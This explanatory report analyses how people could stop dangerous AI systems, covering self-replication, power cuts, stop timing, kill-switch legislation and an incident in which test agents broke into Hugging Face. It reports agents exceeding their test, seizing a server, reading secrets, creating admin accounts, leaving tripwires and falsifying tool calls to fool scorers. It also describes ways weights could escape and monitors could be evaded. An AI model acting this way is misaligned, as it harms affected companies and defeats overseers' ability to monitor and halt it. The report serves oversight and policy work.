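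The caveat also applies to models that developers have since replaced. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that newer models could gain access to another company's machines in real conditions, which is one of the skills self-replication requires. Copying a terabyte of weights out and keeping them running elsewhere would take considerably more. An agent built on an open-weight model wouldn't have to steal the weights, because it could download them. Tests on closed models may therefore overstate how difficult self-replication is for open ones.

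### Cutting a data centre's power

Colgan and colleagues argue that officials would most want to cut a data centre's power in a "middle-range" case, where a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable hardware and no developer can shut down its software. Their example is a licensed cyber agent that deceives its deployer with false logs, breaks into hospitals and utilities, extracts payments disguised as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the people defending against it. They expect that officials might quickly disregard legal and organisational obstacles if civilisation were threatened.

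Colgan and colleagues call disconnection from the grid "at best a weak backstop". They identify five ways it could fail, including the difficulty of physically locating the agent, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainty about an order to disconnect. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the rules for the US grid don't anticipate an urgent disconnection of an industrial site, and that an agent might copy itself while officials were obtaining a court order. Even if the law allowed an immediate cut, backup power could keep the site running.

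Data centres are built to keep running when the grid fails. Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which backup power kept them running. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that PJM, the grid operator serving Virginia and many other states, has had three large events of this kind.

| Date | Load that moved to backup power | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2024 | About 1,500 MW | Most of it stayed off the grid for hours |
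| 17 February 2025 | About 1,800 MW | The grid operator had to act quickly to prevent damage |
| 22 July 2026 | About 3,800 MW | PJM needed nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within limits |

In 2024, a power line fault caused a series of voltage dips, and data centres in the area responded by switching to their backup systems, according to the *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* counted 60 data centres, while Blunt and Hiller (2026), in *A New Threat to Power Grids*, counted about 70, and roughly 40 in the 2025 event. The load figures for 2024 and 2025 come from NERC's chief engineer, as reported in Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

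Colgan and colleagues describe the data centres' grid connection as "severed" in the events they refer to. That would be misleading for 2024, because the data centres' own protective equipment disconnected the load. The American Public Power Association reports that none of the utility's equipment did. According to Power Magazine, this protective equipment typically switches a data centre to backup power after three voltage disturbances within a minute, and the data centre stays on backup until someone reconnects it by hand. As a result, about 1,260 megawatts of load stayed off the grid for hours.

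These events are good evidence about the effect of a deliberate power cut, even though nobody was trying to shut the sites down, because the computers lost grid power and kept running. They show that backup power can last for hours, but whether it would last for a week depends on how much fuel a site stores and whether anyone can deliver more. Police could stop the fuel deliveries, but at that point they could just enter the building and open the breakers.

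Cutting the grid supply is therefore least useful when the site operator doesn't shut the system down, which is when officials most need it. A cooperative operator can shut off the accelerators and their backup power directly, so officials don't need the utility. An operator who refuses, or whom an agent has deceived, will let the backup generators start.

Suddenly cutting power to a data centre can also disrupt the grid. According to PJM, when some data centres disconnected in July 2026, they caused high voltage, which led a second group with a load of 1,099 megawatts to disconnect too. A utility that instantly cut off a 1.5-gigawatt site would remove as much load as the grid lost in the whole 2024 event. It could reduce the supply in stages or have power stations ready to lower their output, but both need preparation, and a gradual cut gives the AI system longer to act.

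Cutting grid power may not affect sites that generate their own electricity. Axios reports that some of the 59 planned data centres are meant to run mostly on their own power, partly to avoid waiting years for a grid connection. Local opposition and worries about reliability may prevent some from being built. Officials could in principle cut off the fuel supply to those that open, but the electricity utility will have little control over them.

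### Measures that would stop everything

If nobody knows where a system is running, one response is to disable every place where it might be. In a 2025 assessment for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer examined several such measures and found serious limitations and risks in each.

The most violent option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, in which a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere damages electronics over a wide area. Vermeer considers its effect on AI highly uncertain, because shielding varies and modern equipment may withstand the pulse. The damage to power, transport and communications, and the risk of nuclear war, make it unattractive in all but the most extreme cases. It would also be very poorly targeted, since a well-shielded data centre might survive while nearby hospitals lost their equipment.

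Another option is to shut down the internet by interfering with its routing or address system, or by disconnecting important equipment. This could make it harder for a rogue system to spread and coordinate its copies, but a copy that already has its weights and accelerators would keep running without a connection. Vermeer expects formidable technical obstacles, severe harm to essential services and only partial success, since the internet has many alternative routes.

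Vermeer also considered releasing software to hunt down the rogue system or take over the computers it needs. If that software also misbehaved, officials would have two uncontrolled programs.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, proposes building a capacity to halt AI before an emergency. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Barnett and colleagues at MIRI, describes what governments would need to restrict the training and running of dangerous models, including ways to locate chips, inspect data centres and control what the chips do. Ansari adds that Barnett and colleagues discuss using electricity data to check that chip factories have closed.

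A draft international agreement that MIRI published in November 2025 would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. That threshold is far lower than most others. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reporting of clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. MIRI's threshold would cover the 128 accelerators behind the firm's 200 instances, but not a single instance running on exactly 16.

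Preparing is better than relying on an electromagnetic pulse, because if inspectors already know where the chips are and who can disconnect them, a government can stop one site without harming everything around it. Some of the preparation also needs little new technology. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as relatively simple to introduce, though it is unclear how well they would work.

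There are nonetheless strong objections to MIRI's proposals:

- **Participation:** Countries that stay outside the agreement can run whatever copies they have, and those that import their chips have reason not to join.
- **Intrusion:** Two or three ordinary servers are enough to exceed the threshold, so inspectors would have to oversee many universities and companies that pose no danger. Raising the threshold would spare them but exempt more copies of a dangerous model.
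- **Readiness:** Barnett and colleagues themselves rate controls built into chips at a low level of technological readiness. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could evade even monitoring devices attached to chips until researchers have made substantial progress.
- **Abuse:** As with chip licences, whoever can halt every large cluster can misuse that power, and requiring several parties to approve each stop may slow it down.

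A more basic difficulty is that the agreement would mainly prevent people from creating dangerous systems and would do less to stop existing ones. Prevention may well be the right priority, since no one has to shut down a system that was never trained. But once a system's weights have spread, even a complete register of large clusters would not cover copies running on smaller ones.

### Three ways to put compute in a definition

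People can control a system without controlling the hardware it runs on. The firm rents its accelerators and can't cut the power at either site, yet it can stop its agent without touching the hardware. A definition that made control of compute a necessary condition would wrongly imply that the firm doesn't control its agent. The usual argument for such a definition is that every system needs compute, but it doesn't follow that everyone who stops a system needs control of its compute, just as a train driver can stop a train without controlling the power station.

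Treating control of the hardware a system runs on as sufficient for control of the system counts too much as control. Someone who can switch off both sites would then control the firm's agent, even though the script would still run at two in the morning. A drafter could avoid this by counting every computer that acts for the system as part of its compute, including the customers' servers. The condition would then be nearly true, but it would only restate the problem of finding everything that acts for the system.

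Owning compute is also different from being able to use it to stop a system. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* (2026) quotes Stuart Russell as saying that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its own compute to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Even if that description is too strong, a company can own every accelerator involved and still not know what is running on them. The article also reports that a UN scientific panel describes loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel's description doesn't mention hardware, and it applies to OpenAI's case regardless of who owned the machines.

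An evaluator should treat compute as one control point whose importance depends on how many places could run the system. If only two sites can run a closed model, halting both would end all new output, so compute should carry a great deal of weight. If thousands of organisations could run an open-weight model, halting the same two sites would stop the firm's instances but no one else's. That may be enough if the problem is the firm's own agent, but not if the danger comes from the model itself.

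The definition could therefore require whoever operates the system to state:

1. the smallest amount of hardware that can run one instance;
2. who holds the weights, and whether anyone has published them;
3. which sites could run a copy, and who can halt each one, with backup power included.

For the firm, the answers might be two servers, one unpublished copy of the weights at each of two sites, and a named contact at each site operator. If an employee left with a copy of the weights on a portable drive, the second and third answers would be wrong, even though none of the accelerators the firm rents had moved. The firm should revise its answers whenever it discovers a leak, and treat the number of possible sites as unknown until it has evidence of where the copy went.

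## Working out whether the stop comes in time

A named contact at each site is of little use if he answers the phone after the weights have left. Whether people "can stop" a system therefore depends on a comparison of times:

detect + trace + decide + execute < the shorter of *time to irreversible harm* and *time to continue elsewhere*.

All the times start when the system begins doing whatever people would want to stop. Detection ends when an alarm reaches a person, and tracing ends when that person knows what to stop and where they can stop it. The decision ends with an order. Execution ends only when the system has reached a safe state, so if the order is to cut the grid supply, execution includes the time that backup power lasts. On the right-hand side, "continue elsewhere" means running somewhere the order does not reach.

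### A 90-minute decision

Suppose that at eight in the evening one of the firm's instances starts sending the model's weights to an outside machine. An alarm reaches the engineer after 15 minutes, and she needs another 20 to find the source. Her managers take 90 minutes to agree to halt all 200 instances, and the halt takes 5, so the last instance stops 130 minutes after the transfer began. For comparison, Perez cites a news report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw Claude Fable 5 after the government's order in June.

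The weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, so the speed of the outgoing connection determines how long the copy takes.

| Outgoing speed | Time to copy the weights | Result of a 130-minute stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | The copy is complete before the alarm |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2 hours 13 minutes | The stop succeeds with 3 minutes to spare |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours 13 minutes | The stop succeeds with 20 hours to spare |

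The managers take equally long to decide in all three rows. If outgoing traffic is limited to 100 megabits a second, they could wait overnight before deciding, but on the fastest connection they would lose the weights even if they decided instantly.

### Which delay to shorten

For the scheduled scripts, the engineer also has to clear the jobs from 30 customers' servers after ending the instances. That takes two and a half hours, which brings execution to 155 minutes and the total to 280 minutes. If the trouble starts after 9:20 p.m., she won't finish by 2 a.m. The table shows what the firm gains by halving each delay.

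| Change | Fastest connection at which she saves the weights | Latest start of trouble at which she clears every script |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.03 gigabits a second | 9:20 p.m. |
| Halve detection | 1.09 | 9:27 p.m. |
| Halve tracing | 1.11 | 9:30 p.m. |
| Halve the decision | 1.57 | 10:05 p.m. |
| Halve execution | 1.05 | 10:37 p.m. |

Faster managers help most with the weights, and a second engineer helps most with the scripts. But the traffic limit helps more with the weights than any of these changes, because it makes copying them take a hundred times as long. Similarly, keeping backups for 30 days gives a customer a month to notice a deletion, which would become permanent within a day if each nightly backup overwrote the previous one.

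A traffic limit slows legitimate work and has gaps. If 200 instances share 100 megabits a second equally, each gets half a megabit, which is plenty for commands, but a 1-gigabyte file takes more than four hours to send. The limit has to cover all routes out combined. If two sites each had their own limit of 100 megabits a second, each could send half the weights, and the copy would take 11 hours. An instance that sent only 10 megabits a second would need nine days to copy the weights, but its traffic might look ordinary enough to go unnoticed.

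Average delays can mislead too. Suppose the managers usually decide in 30 minutes but take five hours on one night in ten, when nobody answers the phone. The average is 57 minutes. If they have 90 minutes, that looks safe, but they will be too late one night in ten. A firm should compare the delay on its slow nights with the time available.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published detailed timelines of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's is in a technical report. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, also reconstruct what the agents did. Two of the three researchers work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and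 the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards to measure it. OpenAI had warnings before the attack. On 27 June an alarm led responders to an earlier run of the same test, in which agents were using an internal software server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic made the server fail, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline and rebuilt it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

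| Time (UTC) | What happened | What was still running |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reached the public internet | The test |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtained internal data from Hugging Face | The test |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents halted together, including the main coordinators | The other agents, which continued the attack |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Agents took their last recorded action against Hugging Face | Agents inside OpenAI |
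| 19 July, 12:03 | An alarm alerted OpenAI | Agents inside OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders began stopping the test | Other work with the same family of models |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and blocked new runs of the test | Other work with the same family of models |

Hugging Face ended the attack at control points on its own side, by revoking credentials and cutting network access. In a statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with ending the attack. But these measures did not halt any of the agents. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that took the resulting error as a sign that the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered.

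The halt on 12 July is harder to explain. Wijk and colleagues infer that an outside process killed the agents, because so many stopped at once and none had discussed running out of budget. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until eight days later, so the halt was presumably luck.

Whether Hugging Face acted in time depends on the harm in question. The agents copied its private source code at 00:50 on 13 July, 44 hours after they first obtained internal data. Their last action came 58 hours after they first obtained that data, so the stop was more than 13 hours too late to protect the code. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models that its users download. This may not be because of the stop, since Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored.

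Detection seems to have been the slow part for Hugging Face as well. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody combined them. Much of the attack also happened on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

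Hugging Face's investigators then lost time because the commercial AI models they tried first unexpectedly refused to analyse the attack. The models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators switched to an open-weight model on their own machines and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

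Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it when it disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. The two companies didn't realise the agents were OpenAI's until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. (Perez's figure of four days fits the time between the disclosure and this discovery.) Until then, no government could have known which company to order to stop its agents. This case supports Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who doubts in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that officials could use such an order immediately against an intrusion.

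Inside OpenAI, responders began stopping the test five and a half hours after the alarm on 19 July. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as keys and credentials, from a storage service and created a new administrator account. One agent solved its assigned challenge at 17:34, three minutes before the stops began.

Almost 12 days passed between the agents' first access to the internet and the first stops, and 98 per cent of that time came before the alarm. Slow detection seems to explain only part of the failure. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But on 27 June the monitoring had worked, and the people who investigated decided not to stop. A faster alarm would not have changed that decision, which is easier to criticise in hindsight because a test of hacking ability can be expected to set off security alarms.

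OpenAI's stop was also incomplete at first. By 23 July it had reports that all work with that family of models had shut down, but it did not stop further training and use of the main model until 25 July, and it found another version running on 29 July. The agents that took control of the server on 19 July came from a different model and used keys and code left behind by earlier agents. Wijk and colleagues also found that some agents had set up tripwires that sent information to the message board after the agents had finished.

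### Knight Capital

A stop can come too late even if the system does not resist it. On 1 August 2012, order-routing software malfunctioned at Knight Capital, a US trading firm. According to an October 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight had installed new code on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders activated an old function that did not track which orders it had already filled, so it kept buying and selling. In about 45 minutes, the software made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

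Starting 89 minutes before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, staff tried to find the fault while the software was still running. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers malfunction too.

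Knight's staff did not need to understand the fault to disconnect the software, but the Commission found that they had no adequate procedures for such an incident. The equivalent mistake with the firm's agent would be to let an instance keep deleting files while the engineer worked out why. If the engineer cut off all 200 instances first, the stop would not have to wait for tracing, but the healthy instances would be interrupted too.

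### Why people leave a working switch alone

The riders who passed the trapped man on the escalator near Boston had a stop button beside them. Perez adds that two of them pulled at him briefly before moving on, and that the first call for help came only after about twenty minutes. Those two evidently saw that something was wrong and were willing to help, so they may have left the button unpressed not from indifference but because they didn't notice it or didn't think it was their place to press it.

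An airline approach is called unstable if the aircraft is too fast, too high or badly aligned as it nears the runway. Airlines require pilots to respond with a go-around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. Pilots practise this in simulators, yet a Flight Safety Foundation study published in 2017 reported that only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches end in a go-around.

One likely reason is that most unstable approaches still end in a safe landing, so a pilot who breaks the rule usually sees no harm from it. A go-around also immediately uses extra time and fuel, and it carries some risk of its own. The firm's engineer will face similar incentives. If 50 odd-looking tasks have finished without trouble, she has reason to let the next one finish, and her managers will notice an unnecessary stop more readily than an unnecessary risk she took by letting a task run.

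### What drills can measure

The firm's daily stops are useful drills for execution, but they don't test the other delays, because the engineer already knows when each stop is due, which instances to halt, and that she has permission.

A better drill would start with the alarm. One night, without warning staff, the firm could have a test instance send a large, meaningless file to an outside machine. It could then record when somebody noticed, identified the instance, gave the order and confirmed the halt. This would reveal problems such as an outdated phone number, or a manager who has to approve every stop but is on a plane. The drill would be worth running on a Saturday, because a weekday drill wouldn't have found the weakness that Hugging Face has since tried to fix.

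Drills are much less likely to change what people do when the evidence is unclear and stopping is expensive. Pilots practise go-arounds but still rarely make them. A manager who halts everything promptly in a drill, knowing that no customer will complain, may hesitate for 90 minutes over a real alarm. The firm can reduce this hesitation by promising not to punish anyone for a needless stop made in good faith, but it has to keep that promise even when the stop was expensive.

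### Automatic triggers and false alarms

An automatic trigger stops the system without anyone having to decide. OpenAI is working on one that would end an evaluation if the staff it alerts don't respond within a short time. That would help if everyone were asleep, but it wouldn't have helped on 27 June, when staff did respond and advised against stopping. OpenAI's new rule that responders pause the activity if they are still in doubt addresses that case better, but its 30-minute limit is too long for the firm if its weights can leave in 13 minutes.

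The drawback of automation is false alarms. Suppose each instance misbehaves seriously on one day in 10,000, and a detector catches 90 per cent of these cases but also gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary days. Over a year, 200 instances would produce about 7 serious cases and 730 false alarms, so only about 0.9 per cent of alarms would be genuine. People who had to answer two false alarms a day would probably soon stop taking alarms seriously.

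It can still make sense to stop every time. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is genuine, *L* the loss that a stop would prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If a needless pause costs $500 and a timely one prevents a loss of $1 million, stopping saves money on average whenever *p* is above 0.05 per cent, so the firm should act on every alarm. If each needless stop wrecks a database migration and costs $50,000, the threshold rises to 4.8 per cent, and the same detector would do more harm than good. Automatic triggers therefore cost much less to use when an instance can halt safely at any moment. The firm could let the trigger pause a single instance or block its outgoing traffic, and let a person decide whether to halt all 200.

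A trigger also depends on accurate data. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, agents had falsified tool calls, so that the record showed one command while another ran. All these cases were small tests in which the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, but the same method could fool a detector that relied on transcripts. A meter on the site's router, which the agents can't alter, would still count the bytes leaving the site.

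## Who may order a stop, and what laws require

The firm's managers take 90 minutes to agree on a stop, and they may spend much of that time working out whose decision it is. The engineer can halt all 200 instances but may not have permission to. A customer whose files are disappearing would want a stop but can't order one, and a government may lack both the access and the legal power to stop the instances. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) call it "dangerously unclear" who would trigger the AI kill switches that US lawmakers want, what the switches would turn off, and what would justify using them.

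### Four questions about a stop

Perez sets out four questions that the law has to answer about stopping any dangerous technology:

1. What can people stop, at which point, how quickly, and with what harm to others? He calls these the technical affordances.
2. Who may stop it, on what conditions, and against whose objection? This is interruption authority.
3. What evidence is enough to justify a stop? He calls this an epistemic trigger, "epistemic" meaning to do with knowledge.
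4. Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting a stop? This is epistemic standing.

All four questions are easy to answer for an escalator. It has a stop button, anyone may press it, a trapped person is enough evidence to justify pressing it, and nobody needs expertise to see the danger.

It is harder to decide who may stop the firm's agent, and on what evidence. Suppose a customer phones to report that an instance is deleting files the customer needs, but the instance's log shows an instruction to delete them. The firm needs to decide beforehand whether a phone call is enough to halt one instance or all 200, and whether to believe the customer or the log. Perez warns that an agent can corrupt the evidence people use to decide whether to stop it, so the log may be unreliable.

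### The European, Californian and Korean texts

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, a category defined mostly by use that includes many systems for recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene in their operation or interrupt them with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. The clause sets no time limit for the halt. Because it joins intervening and interrupting with "or", a provider might argue that a way to override single outputs is enough. The legislators probably didn't intend that, but a drafter can avoid the argument by requiring both.

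Article 26(5) also requires deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work, to suspend their use of a high-risk system if they have reason to consider that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They must inform the provider and the authorities "without undue delay", but the article doesn't apply that phrase to the suspension. One deployer's suspension doesn't stop the copies that other deployers use.

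Perez objects that the Act doesn't specify who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when operation may resume. The first objection is slightly overstated, because Article 79 lets national authorities require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system. But they may give the company up to 15 working days to comply, which suits a faulty product better than an agent that is sending its weights to an outside machine.

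California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, was more exact about copies. It would have required developers of very expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The term covered a model's training, the model itself, and derivatives such as further-trained versions, as long as the developer controlled them. For the firm, that would include every instance at both sites but not a copy on a former employee's drive. It would not cover the script scheduled for 2 a.m., because the script is neither a model nor a derivative of one.

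Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, but Perez notes that it operates only when a government agency requests it. The European clause instead lets whoever oversees the system initiate a stop. "Services" may also cover less than "systems", since a company can withdraw a service from users and keep running the model behind it.

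### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The most detailed text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. Companies under it would have to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

- stop inference, which means running a model to produce output;
- terminate users' access;
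- suspend access for particular accounts, users or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

The sponsors describe the duty a little differently. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, developers would have to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. The bill lists throttling as a graduated measure that the Secretary of Homeland Security must consider when writing the detailed rules, not as one of the four required capabilities. Other measures on that list include disabling a single capability and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version.

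The bill lists shutting down separately from stopping inference and ending access, so shutting down presumably means something more, but the bill doesn't define it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would publish voluntary standards for shutdown within 180 days.

The bill applies to a company only if it offers the system to others, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and runs a system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. The firm's model would fall far short of the computing threshold, because training a model of that size takes about 2 million accelerator-hours, which would cost $6 million at $3 an hour.

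Copies outside the company are a larger gap. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from his office, Rep. Ted Lieu says that the bill as written does not affect open-weight models. That could change, because the Secretary would update the definitions every year and would have to consider how developers release their weights.

| Text | What must stop | Whose copies | How fast | Who decides | How operation resumes |
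|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | A high-risk system, in a safe state | The deployer's | No time limit | The people overseeing the system | No rule |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Use of a high-risk system | The deployer's | No time limit for the suspension | The deployer | No rule |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training, the model and its derivatives | Those the developer controls | Promptly | The developer | No rule |
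| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Inference, access or the whole system | The company's | No fixed deadline | The company, or the Secretary after an incident | No rule |

### When the Secretary could order a stop

The Secretary could order a company to act after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

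- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- There is a loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

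The loss-of-control trigger is very broad because it requires no harm. If the firm were large enough for the bill to apply, an instance that deleted a customer's live files instead of old logs might qualify. The triggers are too narrow in another respect, because even strong evidence that a system will cause a disaster tomorrow doesn't justify an order today unless one of the four incidents has already happened.

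The bill also excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* points out that an incident like the Hugging Face attack would therefore not seem to trigger it. A government lawyer could argue that the agents had left the test environment when they broke into another company's servers. It is unclear from the text whether "outside" testing refers to where the agents acted or to why they were running. This matters because developers tend to test dangerous abilities before releasing a model.

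After an order, the company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable". Officials would then check compliance through audits, operating data or inspections. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days.

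The bill has no rule for lifting an order once the company has fixed the fault. A repair will often take more than 48 hours, and by then the company may have lost its chance to ask for reconsideration. It could still go to court, but judges would review whether the original order was lawful, not whether the system is now safe to restart.

The penalty for disobeying an order is up to $20 million a day. That maximum is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from its system, but only about a seventh of the daily revenue of one that earns $50 billion. The largest developers would therefore have the weakest financial reason to obey. The bill also excuses violations caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose off-switch failed in an emergency might avoid a penalty by repairing it three weeks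 later.

### Other US proposals

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch but would let the companies decide when to use it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent. Senator Rand Paul objected and instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. Such an objection blocks only the fast route, though The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports that Paul had "officially killed" the attempt.

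WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two other proposals. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, it would allow action before any incident had occurred, but an order to stop developing a model would not necessarily halt instances already in use. The Stop Rogue AI Act would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to develop ways to discover and control AI agents. Officials need to know that an agent is running before they can order anyone to stop it.

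Senators have also discussed letting the government block the release of unsafe models and letting companies challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that any such law is unlikely to pass, because President Trump has suggested that existing powers are adequate.

Feldgoise and colleagues list two further proposals in Congress for AI kill switches, Senate bill 5417 and one from Representative Kean. They also list an executive order that California's governor issued on 18 September. His office said the order was meant to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI kill switch. According to Perez, Congress had enacted no law on stopping AI systems as of early October, and on 12 November Feldgoise and colleagues still described the kill-switch requirements as proposals.

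### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has already caused a company to withdraw an AI model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave, with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. In Fable 5, classifiers (programs that sort requests) sent questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

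On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so everyone lost access. Even a much narrower order, such as one covering only people abroad who worked in cybersecurity, would probably have had the same effect. The effect of an order depends on which users the company's software can tell apart.

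According to Perez, the government cited a demonstrated bypass of the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process based on technical facts.

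Both sides agreed that a bypass existed. They disagreed about whether it justified a stop and who should make the final decision, which are Perez's third and fourth questions. The directive is unpublished, and its legal basis is unstated. An executive order on AI from a week earlier didn't provide one, since it expressly declined to authorise compulsory approval of new models.

Access returned in stages. The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 by 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Before that, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the bypass. Perez calls this a structured reopening and observes that current laws on stopping AI barely cover such a step. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the order, which affected the public for 19 days.

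### Whether ending access is a shutdown

Withdrawing a model from its users doesn't guarantee a shutdown, because copies, subagents and scheduled jobs may keep running. The 12 June order covered who could use the models, and a company could obey such an order while its permitted staff kept running the models internally.

The difference between ending access and shutting down is small for a chatbot, which does nothing without requests, but much larger for agents. If the firm's customers lost access, the 200 instances could keep working through their queued tasks. The AI Kill Switch Act is right to list the two actions separately. An official who wants the system to stop acting should order a shutdown and name the subagents and scheduled jobs, because the bill's wording may not cover them. It defines an AI system to include software that "operates autonomously through the utilization of" AI.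 That would cover the program around a model, but probably not an ordinary script that the model wrote earlier.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez found that nothing stopped the system in about 80 per cent of 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Two language models from different laboratories coded the incidents independently, following a protocol he fixed in advance. They recorded what stopped the system, who stopped it and, if nothing did, whether anything could have.

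In cases where a stop was possible but absent, what was missing depended on the kind of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody usually had a practical way to intervene but no clear authority to do so. With vehicles, robots and agents, the technical means to stop them were mostly missing. If this pattern is right, a law that only requires off-switches would help with the second group but do little for the first.

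The 80 per cent figure doesn't measure how often attempts to stop AI systems fail. The database probably leaves out successful early stops, because a malfunction that someone halts before it does harm may never be recorded. Suppose people halt 500 of 1,000 malfunctions before they do harm, and 400 of the other 500 are never stopped. If the database contains only the second 500, it will suggest a rate of 80 per cent, when the true rate is 40 per cent. Some incidents may also leave nothing to stop. Switching off the program that made a deepfake, for example, doesn't remove the copies already circulating.

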